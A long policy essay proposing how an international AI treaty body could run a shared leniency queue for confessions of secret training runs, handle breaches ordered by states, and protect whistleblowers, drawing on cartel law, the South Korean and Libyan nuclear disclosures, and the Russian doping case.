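A hash proves that a text existed at a certain time without revealing it. A violator could log a sealed confession on the first day of a secret training run and open it only if inspectors came close to finding the run. A friendly regulator could do the same for every laboratory it wanted to protect. An entry should therefore count abroad only if its full text reaches the international body within an hour. The laboratory would then face the usual deadlines for securing evidence and explaining the breach. Unopened entries would expire, and the body would publish how many each regulator had let expire.

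The body would need the full text anyway to rank the filings. Aspen's lawyers describe a building with a lease and Beech's engineers describe a training run, so the hashes of their filings would look unrelated even though both concern the same chips. Somebody has to read both filings to decide whether they overlap.

The main drawback of the log is that people outside the national regulator learn about the confession. According to the International Competition Network, a company may fear that disclosure will lead to damages claims, new investigations in countries where it has not applied for leniency, and retaliation from other cartel members. A few officials at the international body would hold every confession that anyone wanted to use abroad, so intelligence services would try hard to infiltrate their office. The MIRI draft agreement would require the body to pass the texts to the United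 States and China, so the agreement would need an exception for the log.

The filer should choose whether to accept this drawback, since many competition agencies already refuse to reveal an applicant's identity to another agency without a waiver. If Aspen prefers secrecy, its regulator can leave the filing out of the log, and Aspen keeps its place only in X. The filer should also be able to send the hash directly to the international body, with its regulator confirming the call. Otherwise an official could delay a disliked laboratory's filing while a favoured laboratory caught up.

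Ranking can reveal a confession too. If the body tells Beech at 14:05 that it is second for the cluster, Beech knows that Aspen has confessed, because nobody else ran the cluster. Beech could hang up and delete its own logs. Telling Beech only about the parts where it is first would not help, because Beech could infer the same thing from silence about the cluster. The body should therefore withhold the whole answer until Beech has copied its logs and listed its chips, within the 72 hours. Beech's lawyers would dislike handing over evidence without knowing its place in the queue. If a trial exercise showed that this kept filers away, the body could answer at once and accept that some evidence would disappear.

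### One clock

The order of filings should depend on one clock, set to UTC. Office hours complicate this. If regulators worked from nine to five, on 1 March the Tokyo office would close at 08:00 UTC, the London office would open at 09:00 and the Washington office would open at 14:00, so nobody could speak to all three at once. The OECD's staff noted that a company can get round this by sending an email, fax or voicemail, which may be an undesirable way to report a cartel. The international body should answer at all hours, and national regulators should accept encrypted forms at night and count each one from its arrival.

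The rules must also state which moment sets a company's place in the queue. Lacerda wrote in 2014 that Brazil's competition authority had three days to issue a marker after a request. BIAC wrote that a company that perfected its marker with the European Commission was ranked by the date the Commission granted the marker. Under the EU directive, national authorities use the time of the original request. If X's regulator took three days to approve Aspen's marker and dated it from the approval, Beech would overtake Aspen because of an official's workload. The international rule should use the time of the request if the request contained the minimum facts. Otherwise, it would count from the moment the filer supplied the missing facts.

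### Near-simultaneous filings

If each filing goes straight into the log, its position there determines its rank, even when filings are seconds apart. The OECD's staff pointed out that a single clearinghouse reduces the risk of conflict between almost simultaneous filings in different countries. If several offices accept filings, X could promise first place to Aspen while Y promises it to Beech, so no regulator should confirm a place abroad until the log has returned its receipt.

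If filers who arrive within the same few minutes could share first place, participants could avoid racing each other to confess. Aspen and Beech could agree to call together if either ever wanted to confess, and neither would have to fear the other filing first. If two entries carry exactly the same time, first place should go to whichever filer secures its evidence sooner, which gives both a reason to copy their logs quickly.

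### Markers that lapse

If Beech misses its 72-hour deadline at 14:00 on 4 March without good reason, it should lose its place for the whole programme at every authority. Aspen's international filing of 3 March then moves up to first for the run and the register. If Aspen's marker for the cluster lapses instead, Beech moves up in the queue for the cluster, including in X. A filer whose marker lapses could apply again, but with a new date. BIAC described the Commission's practice in the same way.

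Applicants can move up only if the queue records more than the first place. Only 11 of the 43 jurisdictions that the OECD examined in 2014 gave markers to later applicants. Canada did so because businesses value certainty. The EU did not, because it thought markers for later applicants would weaken the race between them. BIAC's proposal also limited the shared marker to the first filer, and later filers would have had to apply country by country.

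An AI queue should record every applicant's place, because otherwise a lapsed marker would leave the queue empty and applicants would have to race to file again. This also protects against sabotage. A laboratory could file a vague marker to block its partner and then let it lapse, but the partner would still be next in line. For the same reason, a regulator that already has an earlier filer should enter the international marker in second place instead of rejecting it.

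### Matching and widening the scope

Two filings compete only where they describe the same thing. The EU uses territory to match a summary application to the fuller one, but territory is a poor guide for AI because a crew can move chips across a border and anyone can copy a model's weights. Suppose Aspen gives the building's address and Beech gives the serial numbers of chips that have since gone to Y. Both filings concern the same cluster, even though the places differ. The body should match filings on the chips, the training run and the false declaration, and use dates and places only to help identify them.

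Each of those items would have its own first filer. Treating whoever first reports any part of the programme as first filer for all of it would let Aspen win immunity for the run and for Y's register by admitting to one building. Matching by item is less generous to Aspen but gives Beech a reason to report everything it knows.

A marker that names a training run would still cover the chips behind it and any declaration that concealed it, as proposed earlier for a single queue. Aspen's first filing named only the cluster, so its widened filing of 3 March added two new items, the run and the register. New items should take the date on which the filer adds them. Giving them the first filing's date would matter only if somebody else had reported them in between, and then it would be unfair to that other filer. Patent law likewise does not give the first application's date to an element missing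 from that application.

This rule is hard on an honest filer whose own staff mislead it. Taladay noted that some companies end up behind a rival because an executive lied to the internal investigation. To prevent some of these cases, the official who takes the call should ask every filer what the chips were doing, who else took part and which other states might be affected. In the DHL case, the judges rejected a duty to follow up on a narrow application, partly because it would favour one application over another, but asking every filer the same questions would avoid that problem.

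If Aspen answered that it did not know what the chips were doing, the official could record that it was confessing to the cluster and to any training run on it. That would be fair, because inspectors who followed up Aspen's filing would find the run. Aspen would then be first in the queue for the run, and Beech would be first only for the register. The designer should let a confession cover unknown uses of a named cluster, but should not accept a general phrase such as "any related conduct", which a laboratory could use to reserve a place for breaches it had not yet discovered.

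### Who settles disputes

DHL first applied to the Commission in June 2007, and the Court of Justice answered the Italian court's questions in January 2016. Few AI laboratories would confess if they had to wait eight and a half years to learn whether they were first. The OECD's staff counted disputes among the costs of running a shared marker, and a system that compares confessions from several countries will have many disputes.

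The official in charge of the log should decide the order and the overlap within ten days. A filer or a regulator could then appeal to a panel of three people, none from a state involved in the breach. The panel would have another thirty days to decide. While the dispute continued, both laboratories would keep their deadlines, and no authority could use what a laboratory handed over as evidence against that laboratory on the disputed item. These time limits are a judgement, and a trial exercise should test them.

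The panel should decide only what happened: when a filing arrived, which chips and runs it described, and whether someone falsified the time. National courts would still decide whether a marker was valid under their own law. This division is necessary in the EU because the Court of Justice does not let outside bodies give binding rulings on EU law. It would also make the panel easier to accept elsewhere. If an Italian court and the panel disagreed about an Italian filing, the court's decision would govern the queue in Italy and the panel's the queues abroad.

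A regulator that backdates a marker should lose access to the log. Its filings would then count only in its own country until the other members were satisfied that it had changed its procedures. Laboratories in that country could still confess directly to the international body, so their regulator's fraud would not end their chance of immunity abroad.

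## Decide what a confession earns when the state ordered the breach

Aspen and Beech could report each other because neither had power over the other. If a government had ordered their programme, confessing would mean reporting officials who could send their directors to prison.

### Why the race weakens

Cartel members are rivals with no one directing them, but in a state programme the laboratory, the chip supplier, the data-centre owner and the officials all answer to one government. That government can cancel the licence of a company that reports a breach, and it can monitor staff closely enough to identify and prosecute an engineer who reports one. It can also promise to reimburse any foreign fine for those who keep quiet.

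Suppose that in the invented cement cartel, the home regulator would have imposed 60 million of the 100 million fine and foreign authorities the other 40 million. A government that ordered the cartel will not collect its share, so immunity is now worth 40 million at most. Silence is worth 36 million to Alder if the others keep quiet (40 million in profit, less a one-in-ten chance of a 40 million fine) and minus 40 million if one of them reports. Let *S* be the loss, in millions, that the government inflicts on a firm that confesses. Alder then does better to confess only if *q*, its estimate of the chance that a partner will report, is above (36 + *S*)/76.

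| Government's punishment for confessing (*S*) | Suspicion at which Alder confesses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47% |
| 20 million | 74% |
| 40 million or more | Never |

Without the government, Alder confessed at 23%. Its partners can do the same calculation, so they also become less likely to report, and the suspicion that starts a race to confess never builds up.

If Alder is sure that nobody else will talk, only the risk of inspection can persuade it to confess. With *S* at 40 million, foreign penalties would have to exceed 800 million for confessing to pay if the chance of discovery is one in ten, or about 267 million if it is three in ten. Better inspections and protection for the person who reports would therefore do more against a state programme than any refinement of the queue.

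Some participants can still race each other to confess because the state does not fully control them. A foreign chip dealer does not answer to the state that ordered the breach, and neither does a remote employee in a third country. If two governments run a secret programme together, each can command its own laboratory but not the other's. A state that only funded or sheltered a breach may also have less control over the participants than one that ordered it.

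### When national law required the breach

Competition authorities have had to decide whether a company deserves punishment for something its government made it do. *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Communities, concerned a cartel that Italian law had created. A royal decree of 1923 set up a consortium of match manufacturers, the CIF, and gave it a monopoly on making and selling matches for the Italian market. Membership was compulsory, the finance ministry set the price, and a committee shared out production. In return for the monopoly, the consortium ensured that its members paid the duty on matches.

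The legislature changed the duty rules in 1993, and the competition authority considered membership voluntary from 1994. A German manufacturer complained that it had trouble distributing its matches in Italy, and the authority opened an investigation in November 1998. In July 2000 it ruled that the legislation conflicted with European competition law and ordered the firms to end their infringements. The CIF replied that firms could not be held responsible for conduct the law had required of them.

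The Court's answer depends on how much choice the law left the firms. If it left them none, an authority may not punish them for what they did before the authority set the law aside. The authority must still refuse to apply the law, and once that decision is final, it can punish firms that continue the conduct. If the law only encouraged the conduct or made it easier, the authority can punish past conduct too, but the legal background counts as a mitigating factor. Temple Lang (2004) wrote in a law journal article on the case that firms have no duty to disobey the legislation until someone holds it contrary to EU law.

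The judges left the Italian court to decide how much choice the CIF's members had, but gave reasons to think they had some. Manufacturers' representatives held four of the five seats on the quota committee and could outvote the official who chaired it. The firms traded quotas under agreements that no law provided for. The CIF had also agreed to buy matches from Swedish Match, a large competitor, which according to the Commission promised in return to stay out of the Italian market.

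A laboratory could use the same reasoning. A laboratory whose government legally required a forbidden training run would face no penalty for the work already done, so immunity would be worth nothing to it. It would have a reason to confess only once somebody with authority declared the order invalid. The international body should therefore send a formal notice to every laboratory it believes is acting under such an order. A laboratory that continued after the notice could no longer rely on the order.

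The Italian match makers had a better excuse than most AI laboratories would have. The decree was a public law, and the Court protected the firms because people should be able to rely on the law as it stands. A government that orders a secret training run will normally have signed the agreement and passed a public law against such runs, and staff who help write a false declaration know they are deceiving inspectors. But EU law overrides national law, whereas an AI agreement might bind laboratories only through their own country's legislation. A laboratory in a state that never passed such legislation would have broken no domestic law.

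### When a ministry claims that it gave the order

Anyone could read the decree in the Italian case, but American courts hearing a dispute over vitamin C had to decide whether to believe a foreign ministry. US buyers sued Chinese manufacturers in 2005 for fixing export prices. The manufacturers and China's Ministry of Commerce told the court that Chinese law had required it. The trial judge was not persuaded, and in 2013 the buyers won a judgment of about $147 million. An appeal court overturned the judgment three years later, reasoning that it had to accept the ministry's reading of Chinese law if that reading was reasonable.

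The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in June 2018. American judges must take a foreign government's account of its own law seriously but need not treat it as conclusive (Howe, 2018, *"Respectful consideration," but not deference, required on foreign-law questions*). The justices did not decide whether Chinese law had required the price-fixing. They told judges to consider, among other things, how clear and well supported a government's statement is, why the government made it, and whether it fits the government's earlier positions. The last factor mattered because China had told the World Trade Organization that it gave up its export controls on vitamin C at the end of 2001.

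The manufacturers won anyway. When the appeal court reconsidered the case, it read the regulations alongside administrative documents and industry reports from the time. It concluded that China had required the companies to collude on export prices and quantities, according to Justia's case summary, *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2021). It then weighed the conflict between the two countries' laws under the principle of comity, the respect that courts show to other states' laws, and ordered the case dismissed. The buyers objected to the court's ten-factor balancing test, but the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in October 2022 (SCOTUSblog, *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*).

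The American ruling protects an obedient company more than the Italian case does. The match makers could rely on Italian law only until an authority set it aside, whereas the American court declined to apply US law to the manufacturers at all. A laboratory that expected the same treatment abroad would see little point in confessing there.

A developer whose state ordered the breach should not count on comity, a court's deference to another country's law, because comity depends on a real conflict between the two countries' laws. If the state that gave the order had joined an AI agreement, it would have promised to prohibit the same training as the prosecuting country. The conflict would then be between the state's order and its own promise, and a judge would have less reason to defer to the order. No court has yet faced this question.

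The larger difference is that China did not admit to breaking any agreement with the United States when it said that it had compelled the price-fixing, whereas a ministry that wrote "we ordered this training run" would be admitting a breach of the AI agreement. The body should therefore give weight to a government's claim of compulsion only if the government signs it, identifies the order and files it as its own confession. Officials could then protect their laboratory only by accepting the blame. Since many governments would sign nothing, a laboratory must also be able to prove the order on its own, with messages, budgets or an account that inspectors can check.

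### How much obedience should count

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), excuses a person who committed a crime on orders only if they had a legal duty to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. If states extended that category to superintelligence researchers, as Scher and colleagues suggested, and did so under the Rome Statute, those researchers could not use superior orders as a defence.

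Duress is a separate defence under Article 31. It requires a threat of imminent death or serious bodily harm, so an engineer whose manager threatened to dismiss her could not use it. Under Article 27, holding public office would neither exempt a minister who ordered the run from responsibility nor reduce his sentence.

These rules apply to people, not companies, but they point to a sensible middle course for both. A state order should reduce the punishment for a breach, and a confession should remove most of what is left. If obedience were a complete defence, a government could protect every laboratory by ordering the breach in writing, and none would need to confess. But the body would be punishing people who had no real choice if it ignored the order entirely.

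| Position of the laboratory | If it stays silent | If it confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A binding order left it no choice | No fine for work before the body's notice, but no access to foreign chips until inspectors can account for the programme | Monitored access to chips, whatever its place in the queue |
| The state funded or encouraged the breach | Reduced fine and loss of access to chips | Immunity for the first filer, reductions for later ones |
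| It went further than its orders | Full penalty for the extra part | Ordinary queue for the extra part |
| It continued after the body's notice | Full penalty for the later work | Ordinary queue, with longer monitoring |

The first row omits the rule that only the first filer gets the full benefit, because a race to file gives little incentive to people who don't expect anyone to talk. But if every participant gets the same terms, each could wait for somebody else to take the risk, so the offer should close once inspectors have found the programme.

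Loss of access to chips is the most effective measure in that row. The Court's reasoning in the match case would rule out a fine, but a supplier's refusal to sell chips to a laboratory that inspectors cannot vouch for is a precaution, provided it ends when the facts are clear. A government might be able to pay a fine for its laboratory, but replacing the chips would be much harder.

### Immunity from the state that gave the order

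Suppose inspectors find the hidden cluster in state X, which X had ordered Aspen to build. X's regulator then announces that Aspen confessed months ago and has full immunity. A place-holding marker would not oblige other authorities to honour the immunity, but it could still protect Aspen in states that had agreed to recognise each other's grants. Aspen's lawyers would also argue that nobody should be judged twice for the same act.

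The ICC's rules account for governments that protect their own people. Under Article 17 of the *Rome Statute* (Public.Law), the Court stays out of a case if a state has investigated it and decided not to prosecute, unless the state was unwilling or unable to prosecute genuinely. One sign of unwillingness is a state acting to shield the person from responsibility. Article 20 sets a similar test for cases already tried. The Court can try someone again if the first trial was meant to shield them, or if it was neither independent nor impartial and was conducted in a way inconsistent with an intent to bring them to justice.

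A leniency programme cannot copy that test directly, because every grant of immunity spares somebody who is guilty. An honest grant differs from a shield in what the authority received in exchange. If X's regulator had passed Aspen's account to the international body, made Aspen shut down the cluster and surrender the model, and opened a case against the officials who gave the order, the grant would look genuine. If the cluster kept running and nobody else faced an investigation, the regulator received nothing in exchange for the immunity.

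The ICC starts by respecting what a state has decided, which suits an AI agreement as long as nobody has shown that the state was involved in the breach. Without that deference, a rival government could challenge every immunity it disliked, and no regulator's promise would be safe. But once the independent panel that settles disputes over the log finds that X directed the breach, the presumption should reverse, and X's immunity should have no effect abroad unless X proves that it was genuine. The consensus rule in the MIRI draft agreement would let the United States or China block a finding against itself, which is a strong reason to have people from uninvolved states decide whether a state directed a breach.

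Aspen should keep its place in the queue even if the body disregards X's immunity. Its managers may have confessed to the only regulator they knew, without realising that another part of the government was behind the programme. Aspen's place would be set by the time recorded in the shared log, which also defeats a backdated marker, and the body would decide on immunity afresh. Aspen would have to give the body the same evidence it gave X, since X's regulator might refuse to pass it on.

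The body could not make X prosecute Aspen, so Aspen might go unpunished at home while facing fines on its foreign subsidiaries and a ban on buying chips. The same test should apply if X imposed a token punishment, such as a small fine, so that X could call the matter closed.

### Can a state confess?

Governments have reported their own breaches of arms control agreements, and South Korea's disclosure in 2004 is a useful example because the breach began inside a state laboratory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states do not divert material to weapons. South Korea's basic agreement with the agency took effect in November 1975. A stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, came into force on 19 February 2004, according to the IAEA Director General's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea*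 (2004). South Korea then had to submit a new declaration.

On 23 August 2004, during talks about that declaration, South Korean officials told the agency that scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The IAEA (2004) announced that, by Seoul's account, the work had produced only milligrams and the government had not known about it. The scientists worked at the state-run Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the institute did not tell its own ministry until late June 2004 and seems to have thought it could hide such a small amount. The Independent reported that Seoul learned of the tests while preparing its declaration, so the new duty to declare had exposed something that one part of the state was hiding from another.

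The confession was not entirely spontaneous, however. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), the IAEA reported that South Korea had turned inspectors away several times in recent years. The investigation also went well beyond the tests of 2000. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, told its board in September about 150 kilograms of uranium metal, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*. According to Arms Control Today, the known unreported work by November included plutonium and went back more than 20 years.

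Dawn's *South Korea made near bomb-grade uranium* reported an average enrichment of about 10% over ten experiments and a peak of 77%, alarmingly close to the 80% to 90% typical of bombs. South Korea said the experiments produced about 200 milligrams in total. At the average enrichment, that contains about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one weapon.

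On 26 November 2004, the chairman of the board announced its conclusion that the failure to report was "of serious concern" (IAEA, 2004). He also noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and he welcomed South Korea's corrective actions. The board made no formal finding of non-compliance and did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

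Critics saw favouritism. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) compared the case with Iran's, which the agency reported on in the same week. South Korea had used 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal in its secret enrichment experiments and Iran 8 kilograms. Yet the agency kept investigating Iran and, in the article's words, failed to give South Korea "even a slap on the wrist". The countries also differed in other ways. An Iranian opposition group had exposed secret sites in 2002, before Iran declared them, Iran was building an industrial-scale enrichment plant, and South Korea was an American ally. A government deciding whether to confess could not tell from these two cases how much of the mild treatment South Korea earned by confessing.

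Libya's case gives a clearer model. In December 2003 its government admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme and agreed to dismantle it. The following March, the IAEA's board formally found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement, but it commended Libya's cooperation and asked for no punishment. It reported the breach to the Security Council "for information purposes only".

### What a state's filing should earn

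A government has much more to fear from the agreement's council than from a regulator's fine. A state that confesses should therefore get a guarantee that the council will not impose sanctions or recommend attacks over the breach it reported, and should keep monitored access to chips. The guarantee should be available only until another filer reports the breach or a member requests an inspection of the site. After that, a confession could still earn the state reduced penalties.

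The best time to offer these terms is when the agreement begins. A state could use its first chip register, due within 120 days under the MIRI treaty text, to admit past breaches without penalty, much as South Korea used its new declaration. The offer should cover only programmes the state shuts down before the 120 days end. Otherwise, a government could declare a forbidden project and continue it.

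Even a full confession should leave a formal finding of breach on the record, as it did for Libya. Otherwise the next council would not know that the state had already used its chance. The state would also have to surrender the model's weights, accept inspections and explain what its scientists had learned. South Korea could argue that the amounts of nuclear material were trivial, but a state that secretly trained a model could rarely make a similar argument, because a state that cheats to get ahead will want a model far above the limit. The inspections should last longer the further the training run went over the limit, because the researchers will keep what they learned.

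Protection should cover only what the state reports. If a government admits to a training run and inspectors later find an unreported cluster, it should face the full penalty for the cluster but keep its protection for the run. Cancelling the whole guarantee would give a government that had left something out a reason to obstruct inspectors instead of correcting its account.

A state should not be able to confess by shifting the blame to its scientists. Seoul said that its researchers had acted without permission, and a government that had ordered a breach could easily say the same. That defence has little support in international law. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs even when they exceed their instructions. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, punishing individuals does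 not reduce the state's responsibility.

For the same reason, the queue should list governments separately from laboratories. If X confesses on Monday and blames Aspen, Aspen should still be first among laboratories when it calls on Wednesday. Otherwise, Aspen's lawyers would have to race a government that can read their messages and delay their call. To receive protection itself, X should also have to release Aspen's staff from their secrecy obligations and promise not to prosecute them for what they tell inspectors.

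Governments may still hesitate to confess, partly because of what happened to Libya. NATO countries bombed it in 2011, during the uprising that overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea's foreign ministry cited this as a lesson in what happens to states that disarm. Even if a verification body promises not to punish a breach, it cannot promise that other states will remain friendly.

A new government has less to lose by confessing, because it can blame its predecessors, and it may want to break with them. The agreement should give its confession full credit even if former ministers ordered the breach, provided that it opens the archives and leaves those ministers to answer for their own actions.

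## Receive a filing when the national regulator serves the violating state

Suppose state X ordered Aspen to build the hidden cluster, and one of Aspen's engineers wants to report it. X's regulator may be honest, but it answers to the government that gave the order, so a call to its hotline could get her arrested. She has to reach the international body without X noticing, and she may need to leave the country before X learns what she reported.

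### When an engineer would take the risk

A simple inequality describes her decision. It is a sketch with invented numbers, and nobody has tested it on real filers. She files if

*dS* + *R* > *qH* + *c*

On the left, *d* is the chance that inspectors would find the breach anyway, *S* is the sanction she would avoid by confessing, and *R* is any reward. On the right, *q* is the chance that X identifies her, *H* is the harm X would then do to her, and *c* covers other losses, such as her career.

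Let *d* be 0.3, *S* 100, *R* 20, *H* 400 and *c* 10. The left side is then 50. If she thinks X has an even chance of identifying her (*q* = 0.5), the right side is 210 and she stays silent. If *q* falls to 0.05, the right side is 30 and she files. She files only if *q* is below 0.1.

Money is a poor substitute for secrecy here. If *q* is 0.5, the reward would have to rise from 20 to more than 180 for her to file. Moving her and her family out of X's reach works better because it reduces *H*.

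X could punish her even if nobody leaks anything. If 12 people know where the cluster is and X punishes one of them at random after an inspection, her risk is 8%. In a team of four, it is 25%. If X would punish the whole team, *q* is 1, and only leaving the country protects her.

### The people who reported Russian doping

Vitaly Stepanov tried for almost five years to expose a state doping programme from inside the agency that was supposed to prevent it. He told Athletics Illustrated that in early 2008 he answered a newspaper advertisement for doping control officers and found that the telephone number belonged to the sports ministry. The ministry was setting up the Russian Anti-Doping Agency, RUSADA, and he joined the new agency.

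Stepanov approached WADA, which oversees anti-doping worldwide, at the Vancouver Winter Olympics in February 2010. He says he told its officials that the state supported doping and that RUSADA had a list of the athletes involved, according to The Moscow Times' *WADA Aware of Russian Doping Since 2010 but Took No Action*. But Olivier Niggli, then WADA's incoming director general, said in 3 Wire Sports' *WADA did not just sit idly by* that Stepanov came with worries rather than a file of evidence. Stepanov sent WADA 200 emails and 50 letters, according to Sports Illustrated's *'60 Minutes:' WADA received 200 emails from whistleblower* (2016).

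WADA could not open its own investigations until a revised Code took effect in January 2015. Before then, its staff could do little except listen to him and keep him safe. They met him in Boston in 2011, when running the marathon gave him an innocent reason to travel.

His wife, the 800-metre runner Yulia Stepanova, was doping at the time, and he had not told her about the emails. She received a ban in early 2013 and decided to help him. On 27 February she wrote to WADA, admitting that she had doped. The German archive page *Yuliya Stepanova und Vitali Stepanov* reproduces her letter. She then secretly recorded Russian coaches and officials until November 2014.

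WADA told neither Russia nor the IAAF, the world athletics federation, about the couple. Niggli later said it was prudent not to tell the IAAF, because its president, Lamine Diack, faced allegations of taking more than $1 million to keep Russian athletes eligible. A French court convicted Diack of corruption in 2020.

By contrast, WADA opened no inquiry when the discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova confessed to doping, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Even With a Confession of Cheating, the World's Doping Watchdog Did Nothing* (2016). Pishchalnikova, who had won silver at the London Olympics, emailed the agency in December 2012. She said that Russian sports and anti-doping officials had told her to dope, and she offered to cooperate. A WADA lawyer called her account "relatively precise".

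Her confession reached the people she had accused. According to Sports Integrity Initiative, WADA says it followed protocol by forwarding her message to the IAAF, and that the IAAF sent it to the Russian athletics federation. In April 2013 the Russian federation banned her for ten years.

The ban may not have been retaliation. Pishchalnikova had been suspended since 31 October after a positive test, and a second offence could have brought a life ban, as The Moscow Times' *Olympian Fails Drug Test, Now Faces Life Ban* (2012) reported. But whoever forwarded the email, it passed through an international federation whose president was allegedly taking Russian money. An AI body that withheld a filing only from X's regulator could make the same mistake by sending it to an ally of X, or to a technical agency where X has influence.

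In early 2014 a WADA investigator suggested that Stepanov contact Hajo Seppelt, a German journalist. The couple left Russia, and on 3 December the broadcaster ARD showed Seppelt's film, which included Stepanova's recordings. The Russian federation responded by suing the broadcaster's staff, Seppelt and both Stepanovs, according to Tetrault-Farber (2015).

A commission set up by WADA reported in *The independent commission report #1* (McLaren, Pound and Younger, November 2015) that RUSADA and the accredited Moscow laboratory had helped athletes to dope and evade detection. Witnesses told the commission that the FSB, the Russian security service, oversaw the laboratory. WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant with the Code, and the IAAF suspended the Russian federation.

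The laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, was one of the organisers. He resigned after the report and flew to Los Angeles that month with the help of the documentary maker Bryan Fogel. In February 2016 Nikita Kamaev, a former RUSADA director who was planning a book, died in Russia. Nobody has publicly proved foul play, but Rodchenkov had reason to be afraid.

In May, Rodchenkov told the New York Times how his staff had swapped athletes' urine samples during the 2014 Sochi Olympics. That summer, a second WADA inquiry, led by Richard McLaren, supported his account. Rodchenkov said in a sworn statement, *Rodchenkov Affidavit* (2017), that he had repeatedly discussed the doping programme with the sports minister, Vitaly Mutko.

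In July 2016, the International Olympic Committee kept Stepanova out of the Rio Games, even though investigators had confirmed much of what she said and the IAAF had cleared her to compete as a neutral athlete. The committee cited her earlier doping and the circumstances in which she had come forward, and invited the couple to watch as guests. The Code makes doping decisions binding on every signatory, but it did not entitle her to an Olympic place.

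In August, WADA disclosed that somebody had illegally obtained the password to her account in the database where athletes record their whereabouts for testers. The couple had been living at a secret address. An AI body should never store a filer's location on the same system as her evidence, and the officials who protect her should keep her location on paper if they can.

WADA later set up a confidential reporting platform, and since 2021 the Code has treated retaliation against people who report doping as an offence. That rule protects an athlete from her coach, but no sporting rule can restrain a security service. WADA's power to investigate probably mattered more than either change. Niggli argued that if WADA had acted on Stepanov's first reports, Russia would have denied everything and the case would have ended there. He may be right about 2010, when the agency had neither evidence nor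 investigators. An international AI body could avoid that excuse by having both from the start.

### A channel that X cannot read

*Article X* of the MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains much of what Stepanov lacked. It would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials who report a violation in good faith, along with family members and close associates at risk. States could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them for reporting, or restrict their movement. Mistreating them would itself violate the agreement. States would also set up domestic channels "interoperable with" the Coalition Technical Body's secure reporting channel.

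Those links are useful when the state is honest, because an engineer who knows only her own regulator can still reach the international body, but they are dangerous in X. If the two systems share a database, an official in X might search it for Aspen's name. Even if he cannot see what the engineer sent, he may see that somebody inside Aspen connected to the national website on Sunday night. X could also run a fake copy of the international site and collect the confessions people submit there.

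National channels should therefore pass encrypted messages to the body and receive only a receipt, and national officials should not be able to search what the body holds. The body should publish its encryption key widely, in print as well as online, so that a filer can encrypt her message before it reaches any national system. She should also be able to bypass the national channel through an ordinary-looking website, an embassy of a member state or a meeting abroad like the one in Boston.

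A larger problem is the rule, two paragraphs below the whistleblower clause, that the body must give the United States and China everything it receives. That rule conflicts with the body's duty to disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. If X were China or the United States, the body would have to hand the engineer's report to the government she was reporting.

Article X of the related treaty text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has nearly identical whistleblower clauses but lacks that rule. The draft agreement could keep the rule for chip registers and inspection results and exempt confessions until the body has released them to other states. Washington and Beijing would dislike the exemption, since each wants to verify the agreement for itself, but each would gain from it because people inside the other's programmes would be more likely to talk. The exemption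 should apply to both governments at once, because an engineer in either country whose report went immediately to the other's government could face a charge of spying.

### Who decides when to tell X

A *notice hold* is a period in which the international body does not tell some or all national authorities about a filing. It delays the duty to notify them but does not change the filer's place in the queue, which the shared log has already fixed.

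| What starts the hold | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The filer's request | It starts at once, and she knows the local danger best | Any filer can use it to keep an honest regulator uninformed |
| A panel's decision | Somebody tests the claim that the state is involved | It takes days, and more people learn of the filing |
| An automatic delay for every filing | Nobody can infer anything from the silence | Honest regulators also have to wait |

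If the body held back filings only from states under suspicion, those states would soon find out. Suppose it usually notified 20 regulators the same evening and one day left out X. A friendly official elsewhere could tell X, and X would know that somebody had accused it. Telling the other regulators is risky even if none of them is friendly to X. If each of 20 regulators has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 18%, which already exceeds the engineer's limit of 10%.

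The default should therefore be an automatic delay of a short, fixed length. Ten days would give a laboratory the 72 hours it needs to secure its evidence and leave the body a week to look for signs that the state is involved. If it finds none, the regulator receives notice on the tenth day. If the filer asks for longer, the three-person panel proposed for disputes, with nobody from X on it, could extend the hold to 90 days. Reasonable suspicion of state involvement should be enough for an extension, since proof is rarely available that early. These lengths are judgements that should be tested in a trial exercise.

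The delay makes it harder to hold places in the queue. Suppose a chip supplier confesses to X's regulator on day four, and the regulator asks the body whether anyone is ahead. A truthful answer would expose the earlier filing. For the first ten days, the body should give every regulator the same reply, that it will answer on a stated date. The regulator would record when the supplier confessed and secure the supplier's evidence, but could not yet promise it first place.

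An extended hold is harder to handle, because X's regulator will expect to hear on day ten whether anyone is ahead in the queue. Saying that nobody is ahead would be a lie and would make the supplier lose trust in the queue, while saying that somebody is ahead would alert X. The body should instead tell each regulator only whether its own filer has a place, and confirm the supplier's rank directly to the supplier once the hold ends. X would learn little from this as long as the body handled every case the same way.

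A dangerous training run may not leave time to wait ten days. If the run is under way and the state appears honest, the panel should let the body call the regulator at once, after warning the filer. Other regulators would learn nothing from this call about the filings the body is still holding. If X ordered the run, telling X would achieve nothing, and the body should seek an inspection instead. The filer might still be in the country when the inspectors arrive. If the body accepted that risk too easily, it would gain a few days on one run but get no more filings from X.

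### Check the story without alerting X

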